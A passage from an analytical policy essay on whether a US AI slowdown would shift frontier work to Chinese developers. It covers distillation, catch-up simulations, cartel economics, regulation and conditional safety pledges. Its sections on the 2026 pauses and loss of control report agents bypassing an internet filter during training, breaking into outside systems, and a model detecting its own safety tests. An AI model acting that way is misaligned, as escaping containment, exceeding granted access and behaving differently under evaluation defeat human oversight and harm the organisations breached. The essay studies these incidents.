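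If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, their progress should have slowed since October. The Information, cited by Tom's Hardware, reports that hidden reasoning is already a problem for DeepSeek. But tighter American rules on renting chips took effect on 19 November, so a wider gap could result from either less distillation or fewer rented chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in Lin's article that the two should affect different work. Less distillation would weaken the updates developers make to existing models through further training, while a shortage of rented chips would delay the large pretraining runs for new flagship models.

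### What followers can do for themselves

Chinese developers have produced original work, much of it on doing more with fewer chips. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and scores several answers to the same question against one another. Developers elsewhere have adopted Chinese techniques, so techniques spread in both directions, which Gan's model leaves out.

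Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that developers short of chips will innovate faster than the leaders. A shortage may encourage efficiency, but testing new methods takes computing power, so it also limits how many ideas a developer can try. OpenAI and Google produced most of the largest advances, including reasoning models.

A stronger objection comes from Beren (2026), who writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* from experience at Zyphra, a developer that distills other models. He reports that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterward, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. He also thinks China has enough experts to write good training examples, and that its laboratories distill because it is faster and cheaper than using them. If he is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese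 developers' costs more than it limited their abilities.

Epoch AI agrees that a follower needs its own reinforcement learning, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the starting point helps. The answer may vary by skill. A model that almost never solves a type of problem learns little from practicing it, and a few thousand good examples may make that practice useful.

Followers can also change their approach. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. The technology blog LatePost, cited by the Hindustan Times, paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. His admission supports the view that borrowing matters now, and his decision suggests that a rich follower may build its own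 research before any slowdown begins. A government might do the same for military reasons. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) finds that Chinese researchers have openly published distillation methods since 2024, so a state project could start from these.

In Gan's formulas, such a follower has a larger *a*. If it doubled its own research in the case above, it would catch up with a halted leader in about eight months instead of twelve, and the leader would have to maintain 41% of its old speed, rather than 20%, to stay ahead. In the fuller version, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months.

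Defences against copying could cause this change. Halving δ alone would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, and ending diffusion would lengthen it to about 30. But if halving δ led the follower to double its own research, it would catch up in only about ten months. A follower probably could not double its research quickly, since it would need more chips for experiments, and chips are what Chinese developers lack most.

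## How much frontier work a slowdown would move elsewhere

The amount of frontier work outsiders took over would depend on how the leaders slowed down and on what outsiders could do on their own. A cap on research, a delayed release and a full pause would each leave outsiders with different things to copy and different customers to win.

### Three outcomes behind one phrase

People who say that a slowdown would "move the work elsewhere" may mean any of three things:

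- Outsiders do more than they would have done, because customers, investors and researchers are now easier to win.
- Outsiders carry on at their old speed and eventually draw level.
- Outsiders slow down as well, because the leaders produce less for them to copy.

The leakage rate is positive if outsiders do more, zero if they carry on as before and negative if they slow down. It can be calculated for capability as well as output. Suppose the frontier normally rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the best outsider is 8 points behind and advancing at the same pace. The leaders halve their speed and gain 7 points a year instead. Without the slowdown, the frontier would have risen by 14 points after one year and 28 after two.

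| Outsiders' response | Their speed (points a year) | Leakage rate | Rise in the frontier after one year | Rise after two years | In front after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do more | 16 | 29% | 8 | 24 | Outsider |
| Carry on | 14 | 0 | 7 | 20 | Outsider |
| Slow down | 10 | −57% | 7 | 14 | Leaders |

If outsiders don't slow down, they overtake the leaders after about 14 months. The frontier then rises at full speed again, but stays 8 points, or about seven months, behind its old schedule. In this example, a slowdown by the leaders alone can't delay the frontier by more than that, however long it lasts.

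The leakage rate alone is a poor guide, because a developer far behind the frontier can improve a lot without advancing it, and one close behind can take the lead even with no leakage. For safety, the more useful measure is how many months each month of restraint delays the frontier.

To estimate how much work a slowdown would move elsewhere, evaluators would have to know how fast outsiders would have advanced without it. They could test the same developers' models on private questions every few months, starting before the slowdown, and track the developers' chips, funding and staff. They could also compare outsiders who copy a lot with those who copy little. ByteDance's founder says his company will not use distillation, while Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using it on a large scale. If Moonshot slowed after the leaders did and ByteDance did not slow, a likely reason would be that Moonshot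 had less to copy.

### What each form of restraint leaves to outsiders

The lightest rules would move almost no frontier work to outsiders. Astral Codex Ten lists several that place little burden on developers, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure. A developer could do all of this and still train its next model at nearly full speed.

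A cap on research computing power would slow the frontier directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, then shift them away from capability research. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. With more than twice the capacity to serve customers, the leaders would probably not keep prices high enough for outsiders to grow.

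Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They consider this too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to arrange something more lasting. But most estimates put China less than a year behind. A company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would have less than a quarter of its former research computing power. Whether its lead would survive depends on which of the three accounts of the American advantage is right.

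| Account | American advantage now | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | The follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed | The leader runs at about half speed and stays ahead |
| Parrack | A leading lab has 3.5 times a Chinese lab's computing power and does research 1.9 times as fast | It has 0.8 times the computing power and does research 0.9 times as fast |
| Institute for Progress (IFP) | 13 months from computing power, about half of which distillation cancels | About six months, most or all of which distillation could cancel |

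The figures in the last column use each account's rule for converting computing power into speed or months, with Chinese developers' research shares held at their present levels. A milder cut would be safer on all three accounts. On Parrack's figures, for example, an American lab that halved its research computing power would still do research about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart.

**Limits on using AI to do AI research** would remove an advantage that outsiders don't yet fully share. Amodei writes that such use has made AI advance much faster since about the summer of 2026. If the leaders gave up only this extra speed, they would return to roughly their earlier pace, which Chinese developers had been matching from several months behind. But an outsider about six months behind would have models good enough to automate its own research by early 2027. It could then speed up if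 it ignored the limit and had enough chips to run many of those models as researchers at once.

If the leaders waited longer to release their models, followers would have older models to distill, but the frontier would not slow. Suppose followers learn only from released models, and the leaders hold each new model back for six extra months. During the first six months, customers would see no new American models, and followers would close about two thirds of the gap between released models. In Gan's formula, that gap eventually returns to its old size, while the gap between Chinese models and the leaders' best internal ones grows by six months. Followers could also learn about unreleased models through theft or from staff who change employers.

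A full pause slows the frontier most at first, but it puts the leaders' advantage at greatest risk if it lasts more than about a year, because followers could have caught up by then.

### The case that the United States can afford to slow down

In December, ChinaTalk published an essay on how American restraint would affect Chinese AI. It considers limits on the leaders' computing power or methods, and longer delays before release. It predicts that limits on computing power or methods would shrink American developers' lead but probably not erase it. Because each step in capability multiplies the computing power needed, even a large cut sets a developer back fewer steps than one might expect.

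The essayist expects release delays to maintain or perhaps widen the real gap between American and Chinese developers. If Chinese developers gain about six months from American work and American companies hold their models back for six extra months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The American companies would lose some revenue, but the essayist doubts that it would all go to Chinese competitors. The essayist concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching a deal with China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also favors domestic rules, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and steal.

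Parrack reached a similar conclusion in October from a different starting point. He considers the advantage in computing power more important than the lead in research. He wants developers to do research more slowly than they could while still selling and using their models. An American lab could match a Chinese lab's research with a fraction of its own chips, or use twice as much computing power as the Chinese lab and still have some left for safety.

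The rest of the chips could run AI workers in business and the armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times China's 0.5. The ratio would be smaller if several American labs each used half a unit for research. A larger number of AI workers might also not make up for lower ability. Kimi K3, for instance, was far behind the best American models at hacking, and running more copies of it might not have closed the gap.

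Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not delay a company. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If slower work prevented such setbacks, a company could finish just as early. But then the slowdown would not give safety researchers any extra time before dangerous models arrived, though it might make accidents less common along the way.

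Parrack also argues that a slower pace would give the leading labs time to improve their security. China could erase the American lead by stealing model weights or research secrets, and he cites RAND's 2024 finding that the labs were not on course to protect themselves against a hostile government. The benefit depends on whether the labs use the extra time that way.

Parrack raises three objections to his own case:

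1. China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If one Chinese project got half the country's chips, a leading American lab would lose much of its advantage, and it would fall slightly behind in speed if it also halved its research.
2. Export controls might fail while American developers were holding back. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that rented foreign computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. How well Washington enforces its rules therefore affects almost half of the total. Beijing's choices matter too. China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States has approved for sale, to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips.
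3. The United States might lose its lead by accident. Nobody outside a company can test its unreleased models, so a warning could come too late.

Gan gives some reason to think a leader could recover a lost lead. In one simulation, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower overtakes the leader, but then slows sharply because it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower borrows most of its progress. The follower could also do lasting harm if it used a temporary lead for an attack.

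Amodei limits an American slowdown to the size of the American lead, which is a stricter limit than ChinaTalk or Parrack sets. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei calling the Chinese projects "unpaced", so Amodei expects them to continue at the same speed. If they slowed too, American developers could slow by more than their present lead without losing it.

His limit is also hard to reconcile with his goal. He wants an extra year or two for work on safety, but most estimates put the lead at six to nine months. By his own reasoning, American developers could not safely take that long without a bigger lead or an agreement with China. The ChinaTalk essay is more optimistic, mainly because it accounts for what Chinese developers would lose by having less to copy.

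### The pauses of 2026

American developers paused some of their work several times in 2026, which offers a weak test of how outsiders respond to a slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two pauses in August. The company stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

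OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably keep to its permitted tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

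Competitors kept releasing models throughout. Ten Chinese companies released 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV, which adds that the big American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12. OpenAI itself began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month, between its two periods of restraint. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident at OpenAI. These releases are weak evidence of how anyone responded to the pauses, because most of the work on the models must have started earlier.

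The gap between American and Chinese models hardly changed. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts it at about six and a half months in late 2026, and Mint puts it at around six. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months. But the pauses were too short to show up in these estimates. The frontier rises about half a point on Epoch AI's index in two weeks and 1.6 points in six weeks, both less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

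The pauses were also partial. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and no other leader stopped its main training runs. A Chinese company had little reason to change its plans for a pause that might end before it could rent more chips. Accidents caused most of these pauses, so nobody announced them early enough for investors or customers to act. An agreed slowdown of a year or more could produce a very different response.

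A better test of what followers do when they have less to copy began in the autumn, after American companies made their models harder to distill. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, one unnamed source said that the new safeguards had partly caused a delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November. Another said that they had slowed Moonshot too. If this is right, at least two outsiders do slow down when they lose access to the leaders' work.

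As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distill, Moonshot also began distilling models from Google and Meta. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while Google and Meta carried on, Moonshot could make the same switch and might slow only slightly.

The tighter American rules on rented chips make the evidence from the autumn hard to interpret. A source expects Moonshot to take a year or more between major releases, instead of its usual six months, if it loses all its foreign computing power, and Tencent has told analysts that its model training will slow. Lin reports that data centers already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get permission to continue. A slowdown by American developers that began in December could have looked safer than it was, because Z.ai and Moonshot would have been slowing then even if every American developer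 had been working at full speed.

### Whether outsiders would build something as dangerous

Premise 5 is that outsiders' systems would be at least as dangerous as those the leaders would have built. The leaders do publish more about safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range, but so did Meta and xAI. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly.

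A few tests compare the models themselves. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards. DeepSeek has released better models since, so the difference may now be smaller.

Open weights make misuse harder to prevent because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. NDTV points out that this is true of open models everywhere, including those from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral. If a Chinese company published a model with the hacking skills that worried governments this year, criminals could use it and no one could stop them by closing an account. It would probably be more dangerous than an equally capable model that Anthropic or OpenAI kept on its own servers.

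The record is less favorable to the leaders on loss of control of AI. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, according to Parrack. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of such activity. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected that it was being tested in about half of its safety tests. The testers said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

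Chinese developers have disclosed no comparable incidents, but that is weak evidence that they have had none. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published its findings. Outsiders with no embedded evaluators and fewer duties to report could keep a similar incident secret. They also have fewer chips, so it would be harder for them to run many agents at once for long.

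An outsider can also make the leaders less careful. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company with such a policy could agree to slow down and still relax its safety requirements in response to an outsider's release, unless the agreement ruled this out.

The delay before outsiders catch up partly offsets these dangers. If China reaches today's American capabilities about six months later, software companies have that long to fix the flaws that American models have found. The delay helps against hacking, but it does much less against a system that nobody knows how to control, unless safety researchers work out how to control it in the meantime and outsiders adopt their solution.

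### Global risk when a follower keeps racing

Gan's simulations account for both the follower's speed and the danger from its systems. They cover the same period as Gan's model of racing labs. A developer "arrives" when it reaches the end of that period and has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's systems can cause a disaster. Safety research lowers that risk, but the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The table gives the chance of disaster anywhere in the world while the follower races.

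| What the leader does | If the first arrival ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Gives 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down to keep monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
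| Does research with models that are some months old | 87% | 97% |

The one-sided pause works well in the first column mainly because the leader uses it for safety research. During the pause, 55% of its computing power goes to safety instead of 5%. Under Gan's formulas, a year at that level reduces the hazard from any given system at a given speed by almost 90%. If the leader spends the year serving customers instead, the chance of disaster is 71%, not far below the figure for a race.

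If both developers pause for 12 months, the chance of disaster is 27%, only slightly below the 29% for a one-sided pause. One reason is that Gan counts no danger from the follower until it reaches the level at which the leader paused, which takes the full 12 months. In reality, a follower slightly behind the frontier would pose some danger, so stopping it should lower the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. Two developers can also pause for longer without changing who is ahead, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

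Domestic rules can raise global risk even when they make the leader's own work safer. Without a follower, the ceiling on monthly risk would lower the leader's chance of causing a disaster from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. With a follower racing, global risk rises to 97% under the ceiling and 87% under the rule about older models. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous systems.

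The rule about older models resembles Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. Gan's result is therefore a reason to worry about that proposal, but a weak one, because the result holds only if the first arrival ends the danger. The first developer to arrive would have to use its AI to stop the other project or make it harmless, so any delay before then would prolong the danger for everyone. If the danger lasts until both arrive, the rule lowers global risk slightly, from 99% to 97%.

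Most of the benefit of a one-sided pause depends on the same assumption. Without it, the pause lowers the chance of disaster only from 99% to 94%, because the follower still has to complete the most dangerous stretch with much less safety knowledge. Even a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79% chance of disaster without that assumption.

The result also depends on the length of that stretch, which takes a developer at full speed 18 months in the main case. If it takes 36, the best one-sided pause leaves a 49% chance of disaster instead of 29%, compared with 87% for a race. All these figures also depend on the assumed 75% chance of disaster at full speed, so the differences between policies are more informative than the figures themselves.

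Gan also assumed, rather than measured, that the follower learns about safety more slowly. If the follower learned as fast as the leader normally does, a one-sided pause would leave a 62% chance of disaster, even if the danger lasted until both arrived. If the follower kept its slower program but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would be 47%, half of what it is when the follower learns slowly and alone.

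## Bringing outsiders in or holding them back

In Gan's simulations, a slowdown by the leaders achieves little if the danger lasts until the follower also arrives. The leaders and their governments could therefore try to persuade outsiders to join the slowdown, bind them by law, or restrict their access to chips. Alternatively, the leaders could hold back only while outsiders stay behind or hold back too.

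### Making membership pay

A firm stays out of a cartel when it would earn less as a member. Members can change this by rewarding firms that join or penalizing those that don't. In the ten-firm example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, a fourth firm would join the three-member cartel for a reward of slightly more than 0.5% of its competitive profit. Keeping the last firm in a cartel of all ten would take a reward of about 24%, because a firm gains the most from staying out when all the others hold back.

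Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only once enough parties have signed. If the ten firms require all ten to join, a firm that refuses earns only its competitive profit, instead of 57% more, so it does better to sign and earn 33% more. But the others may not carry out the threat to abandon the agreement if one firm refuses, because the remaining nine could still earn 25% more than under competition by going ahead without it.

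The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined such a clause with penalties and rewards. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In 1990 members banned imports of the chemicals from non-members, and in 1993 they banned exports to them. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. In 1990 members set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and promised to enlarge it if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), credits the trade rules with much of this success.

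The ozone treaty could pay for safer chemicals that did the same job, but nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model. Members of an AI agreement would therefore find it harder to offer outsiders something suitable. Chips or early access to frontier models would attract outsiders but also speed them up. Sharing safety methods would not speed them up, and Gan's simulations suggest it could greatly reduce the danger. But once the leaders publish a method, outsiders can use it without joining.

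Members could also withhold chips, cloud services or access to their markets. Governments would have to do most of this, because companies that jointly refused to supply a competitor might break competition law. A ban on products would miss much of what outsiders' models produce. The ozone treaty's members considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. Customs officers would have the same trouble with software written with an outsider's model.

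Anthropic has in effect proposed a minimum-participation clause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did too. It wanted several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Such a clause protects Anthropic from being the only one to stop, but it also lets the least willing developer decide whether anyone stops. Requiring fewer developers to take part would weaken that veto but leave more of them outside the agreement.

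### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's membership would matter most, and its government has begun talking to Washington about AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) gives the Chinese account of the first exchanges, held during trade talks in September. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

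In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

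Neither government has accepted any limit on how fast it develops AI, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The incident channel could still help after an accident, but it would do less to support a slowdown. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see each other's progress to slow down, and this channel covers only incidents that a government chooses to report.

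### Laws that cover a whole market

A law can bind outsiders without their consent, and it can cover everyone who trains or sells a model in a country, including companies founded after it passes. Felstead adds that a legal duty to stop at certain capability levels would remove most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

The European Union's AI Act already works this way. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and adds duties for models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. European regulators can keep a model off their market, but they cannot stop a company from training it in China or the United States.

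The law Amodei proposed in November would go further by letting a government agency block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as close to a license to train, since the agency could act even without imminent danger. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power used for research. He now prefers capability thresholds, which reward a company for making its models safer. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They called for shared limits on capability, but Parekh notes that they named no one to enforce them.

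HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that the law would bind only American laboratories. That is mostly true of its limits on training, but its testing rules could also apply to foreign models sold in the United States, depending on how Congress wrote them. Even then, a Chinese developer shut out of the American market would lose only its sales there, and companies such as Moonshot rely more on investors than on sales.

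The size threshold decides which newcomers a law covers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn used the 10^25 figure to define a frontier model. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks argues that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to HotAir, today's frontier models take about 10^27 calculations, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

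Sacks has a point about start-ups. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 calculations costs about $14 million, which many of them can raise. But that threshold is also too high to catch some capable models. Kimi K2 Thinking, which came close to Grok 4, took less than half of 10^25 calculations by Epoch AI's estimate. A lower threshold would catch such models along with many harmless ones. A capability threshold fits the danger better, but an agency has to test a model to know whether it exceeds the threshold, so it would probably still need computing power or spending as a first filter.

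### Models that people have already downloaded

Some American politicians want to keep Chinese models out altogether. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Other proposals would stop only federal agencies from using it.

Governments can block a company's app or website fairly easily. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model or use a copy on another company's servers. A copy runs without contacting its developer, and users can retrain and rename it until its origin is hard to recognize.

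A ban could still keep large commercial hosts, such as American cloud companies, from offering Chinese models, and those models would then lose most of their paying business. It would not remove private copies or stop Chinese developers from training the next model. American companies would also lose access to models that HotAir describes as up to 30 times cheaper than the alternatives.

A ban on open-weight models could let the incumbents charge more for routine work, since these models now keep prices close to cost. American newcomers would also benefit from higher prices, and the extra revenue might help them pay for frontier training while the incumbents held back.

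### Widening the lead

Governments can also slow outsiders by limiting the chips they can buy or rent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic supports this with an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That lead would cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work.

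The lower end of the range looks possible based on the Institute for Progress's figures, since the United States would keep its full 13-month lead from computing power if nobody could distill American models. The upper end is much harder to reach. Each doubling of the ratio in computing power adds 3.25 months to the lead, so a 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 170 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 now.

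Anthropic expects the advantage to compound because better models help developers do research. But Amodei wants to slow this feedback, so an American company that followed his proposed waiting period would give up part of the effect expected to widen its lead.

Anthropic also argues that safety talks with China go best when the American lead is large. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a very large lead could be dangerous, because China might think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. After Amodei's September essay, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

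Unlike the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol, the chip controls would not end if China accepted a limit. Amodei wants Washington to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping the controls, and Bessent confirmed after the Shenzhen meeting that limits on advanced chips would stay (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). Such controls slow Chinese developers but give Beijing no reason to agree to a limit. Washington could offer to license some chips for data centers that foreign inspectors could monitor, though it would lose part of its lead if China later expelled the inspectors.

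So far the controls have not prevented talks. Tighter American rules on renting chips took effect on the same day that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. But Beijing gives up little by talking, much less than it would by limiting its AI companies.

### Restraint that depends on what others do

Some companies account for competitors in their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not provide them, but it dropped that promise in a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

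OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements in response to a competitor's release only if it first confirms that the risk has really changed, announces the decision publicly, and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) is vaguer, noting that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's own use of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

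Such clauses have a reasonable purpose. A careful company that stops while careless ones continue may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. A company is also more likely to promise restraint if it knows it won't be bound by the promise after everyone else has gone ahead.

However, whether developers pause can depend on how their promises are worded. Suppose three developers are equally advanced and each promises to pause if it has a significant lead. None of them has a lead, so nobody pauses, even if all three would rather stop together. If each instead promises to pause when the other two verifiably do so, all three can stop. Anthropic's February policy resembles the first promise, and its June statement resembles the second. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clause that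 requires a significant lead might almost never apply.

One outsider could also trigger several clauses. If Moonshot published a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI might relax its requirements, and Google might then conclude that the industry had not adopted the protections. To limit this, companies could tie the exception to the capability the outsider has reached. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw, restricting access to an equally capable model protects fewer people, but that doesn't justify releasing a much stronger one. An independent evaluator could judge whether the condition had been met, since a company under commercial pressure may be quick to decide that it has.

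The companies have recently behaved somewhat better than their clauses suggest. Anthropic postponed its next training run even though OpenAI and Google were still releasing models, and it says no safety or security incident caused the delay. But the delay is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

### The charge that safety rules protect the incumbents

Many critics think the real purpose of these rules is to keep competitors out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a dominant firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule burdens its rivals more. Rivals then sell less, the price rises, and the dominant firm earns more if the price increase outweighs its own extra cost. It does not have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss.

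The earlier cartel example shows the effect. Customers buy 100 − P units at price P, and outsiders respond strongly to the price (s = 2). A safety rule then adds 2 to the members' cost per unit and 11 to the outsiders'.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 33.3 | 38 |
| Members' sales | 40 | 48 |
| Outsiders' sales | 26.7 | 14 |
| Members' profit | 533 | 768 |
| Outsiders' profit | 178 | 49 |

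The members' profit rises by 44% even though their costs go up, entirely because the rule raises outsiders' costs by more. If the rule had added 2 to everyone's cost, the members' profit would have fallen to 507.

The economist Oliver Williamson found a similar pattern in an American court case, *Pennington*. A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of agreeing on higher wages to drive out small mines. The small mines used more labor per ton, so the same wage hurt them more.

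Safety rules could well work this way in AI. A company with $40 billion in revenue can easily absorb the cost of an audit team, while the same cost may force a start-up to delay its first product. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argue similarly in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that large companies use government to block start-ups. They have an interest too, since their firm has invested in newcomers such as Mistral and Thinking Machines.

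The writer Cory Doctorow criticizes the technology giants from the opposite direction. In *Regulating Big Tech makes them stronger, so they need competition instead*, a 2019 essay in The Economist, he argued that costly duties, such as filtering everything users upload, entrench the few companies that can afford them. He would rather weaken the giants by making it easier to compete with them. If several companies can build dangerous AI, though, more competition may add to the danger, as it does in Gan's model.

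Sacks calls the proposed testing agency a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China won, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent, because they will depend on the industry if its funders pay them well and will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspect if nobody pays them well.

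Chinese state media make the same charge about countries. The Global Times, quoted by HotAir, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei says openly that he wants to hold back Chinese projects, because he fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI. Holding them back would also benefit Anthropic commercially, and the two motives lead to the same policy.

Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Zvi reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new law, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted to protect itself would have little reason to ask for either.

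Anthropic's lobbying has been less convincing. According to Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, as reported by Common Dreams, the company's draft bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs said some ideas about pacing were still too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

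Sacks thinks the draft covered too many companies, and Bullock thinks it restrained them too little. Both could be right, because a law that required expensive paperwork from every developer but rarely stopped a dangerous model would burden newcomers and do little for safety.

### How to tell a safety rule from an exclusionary one

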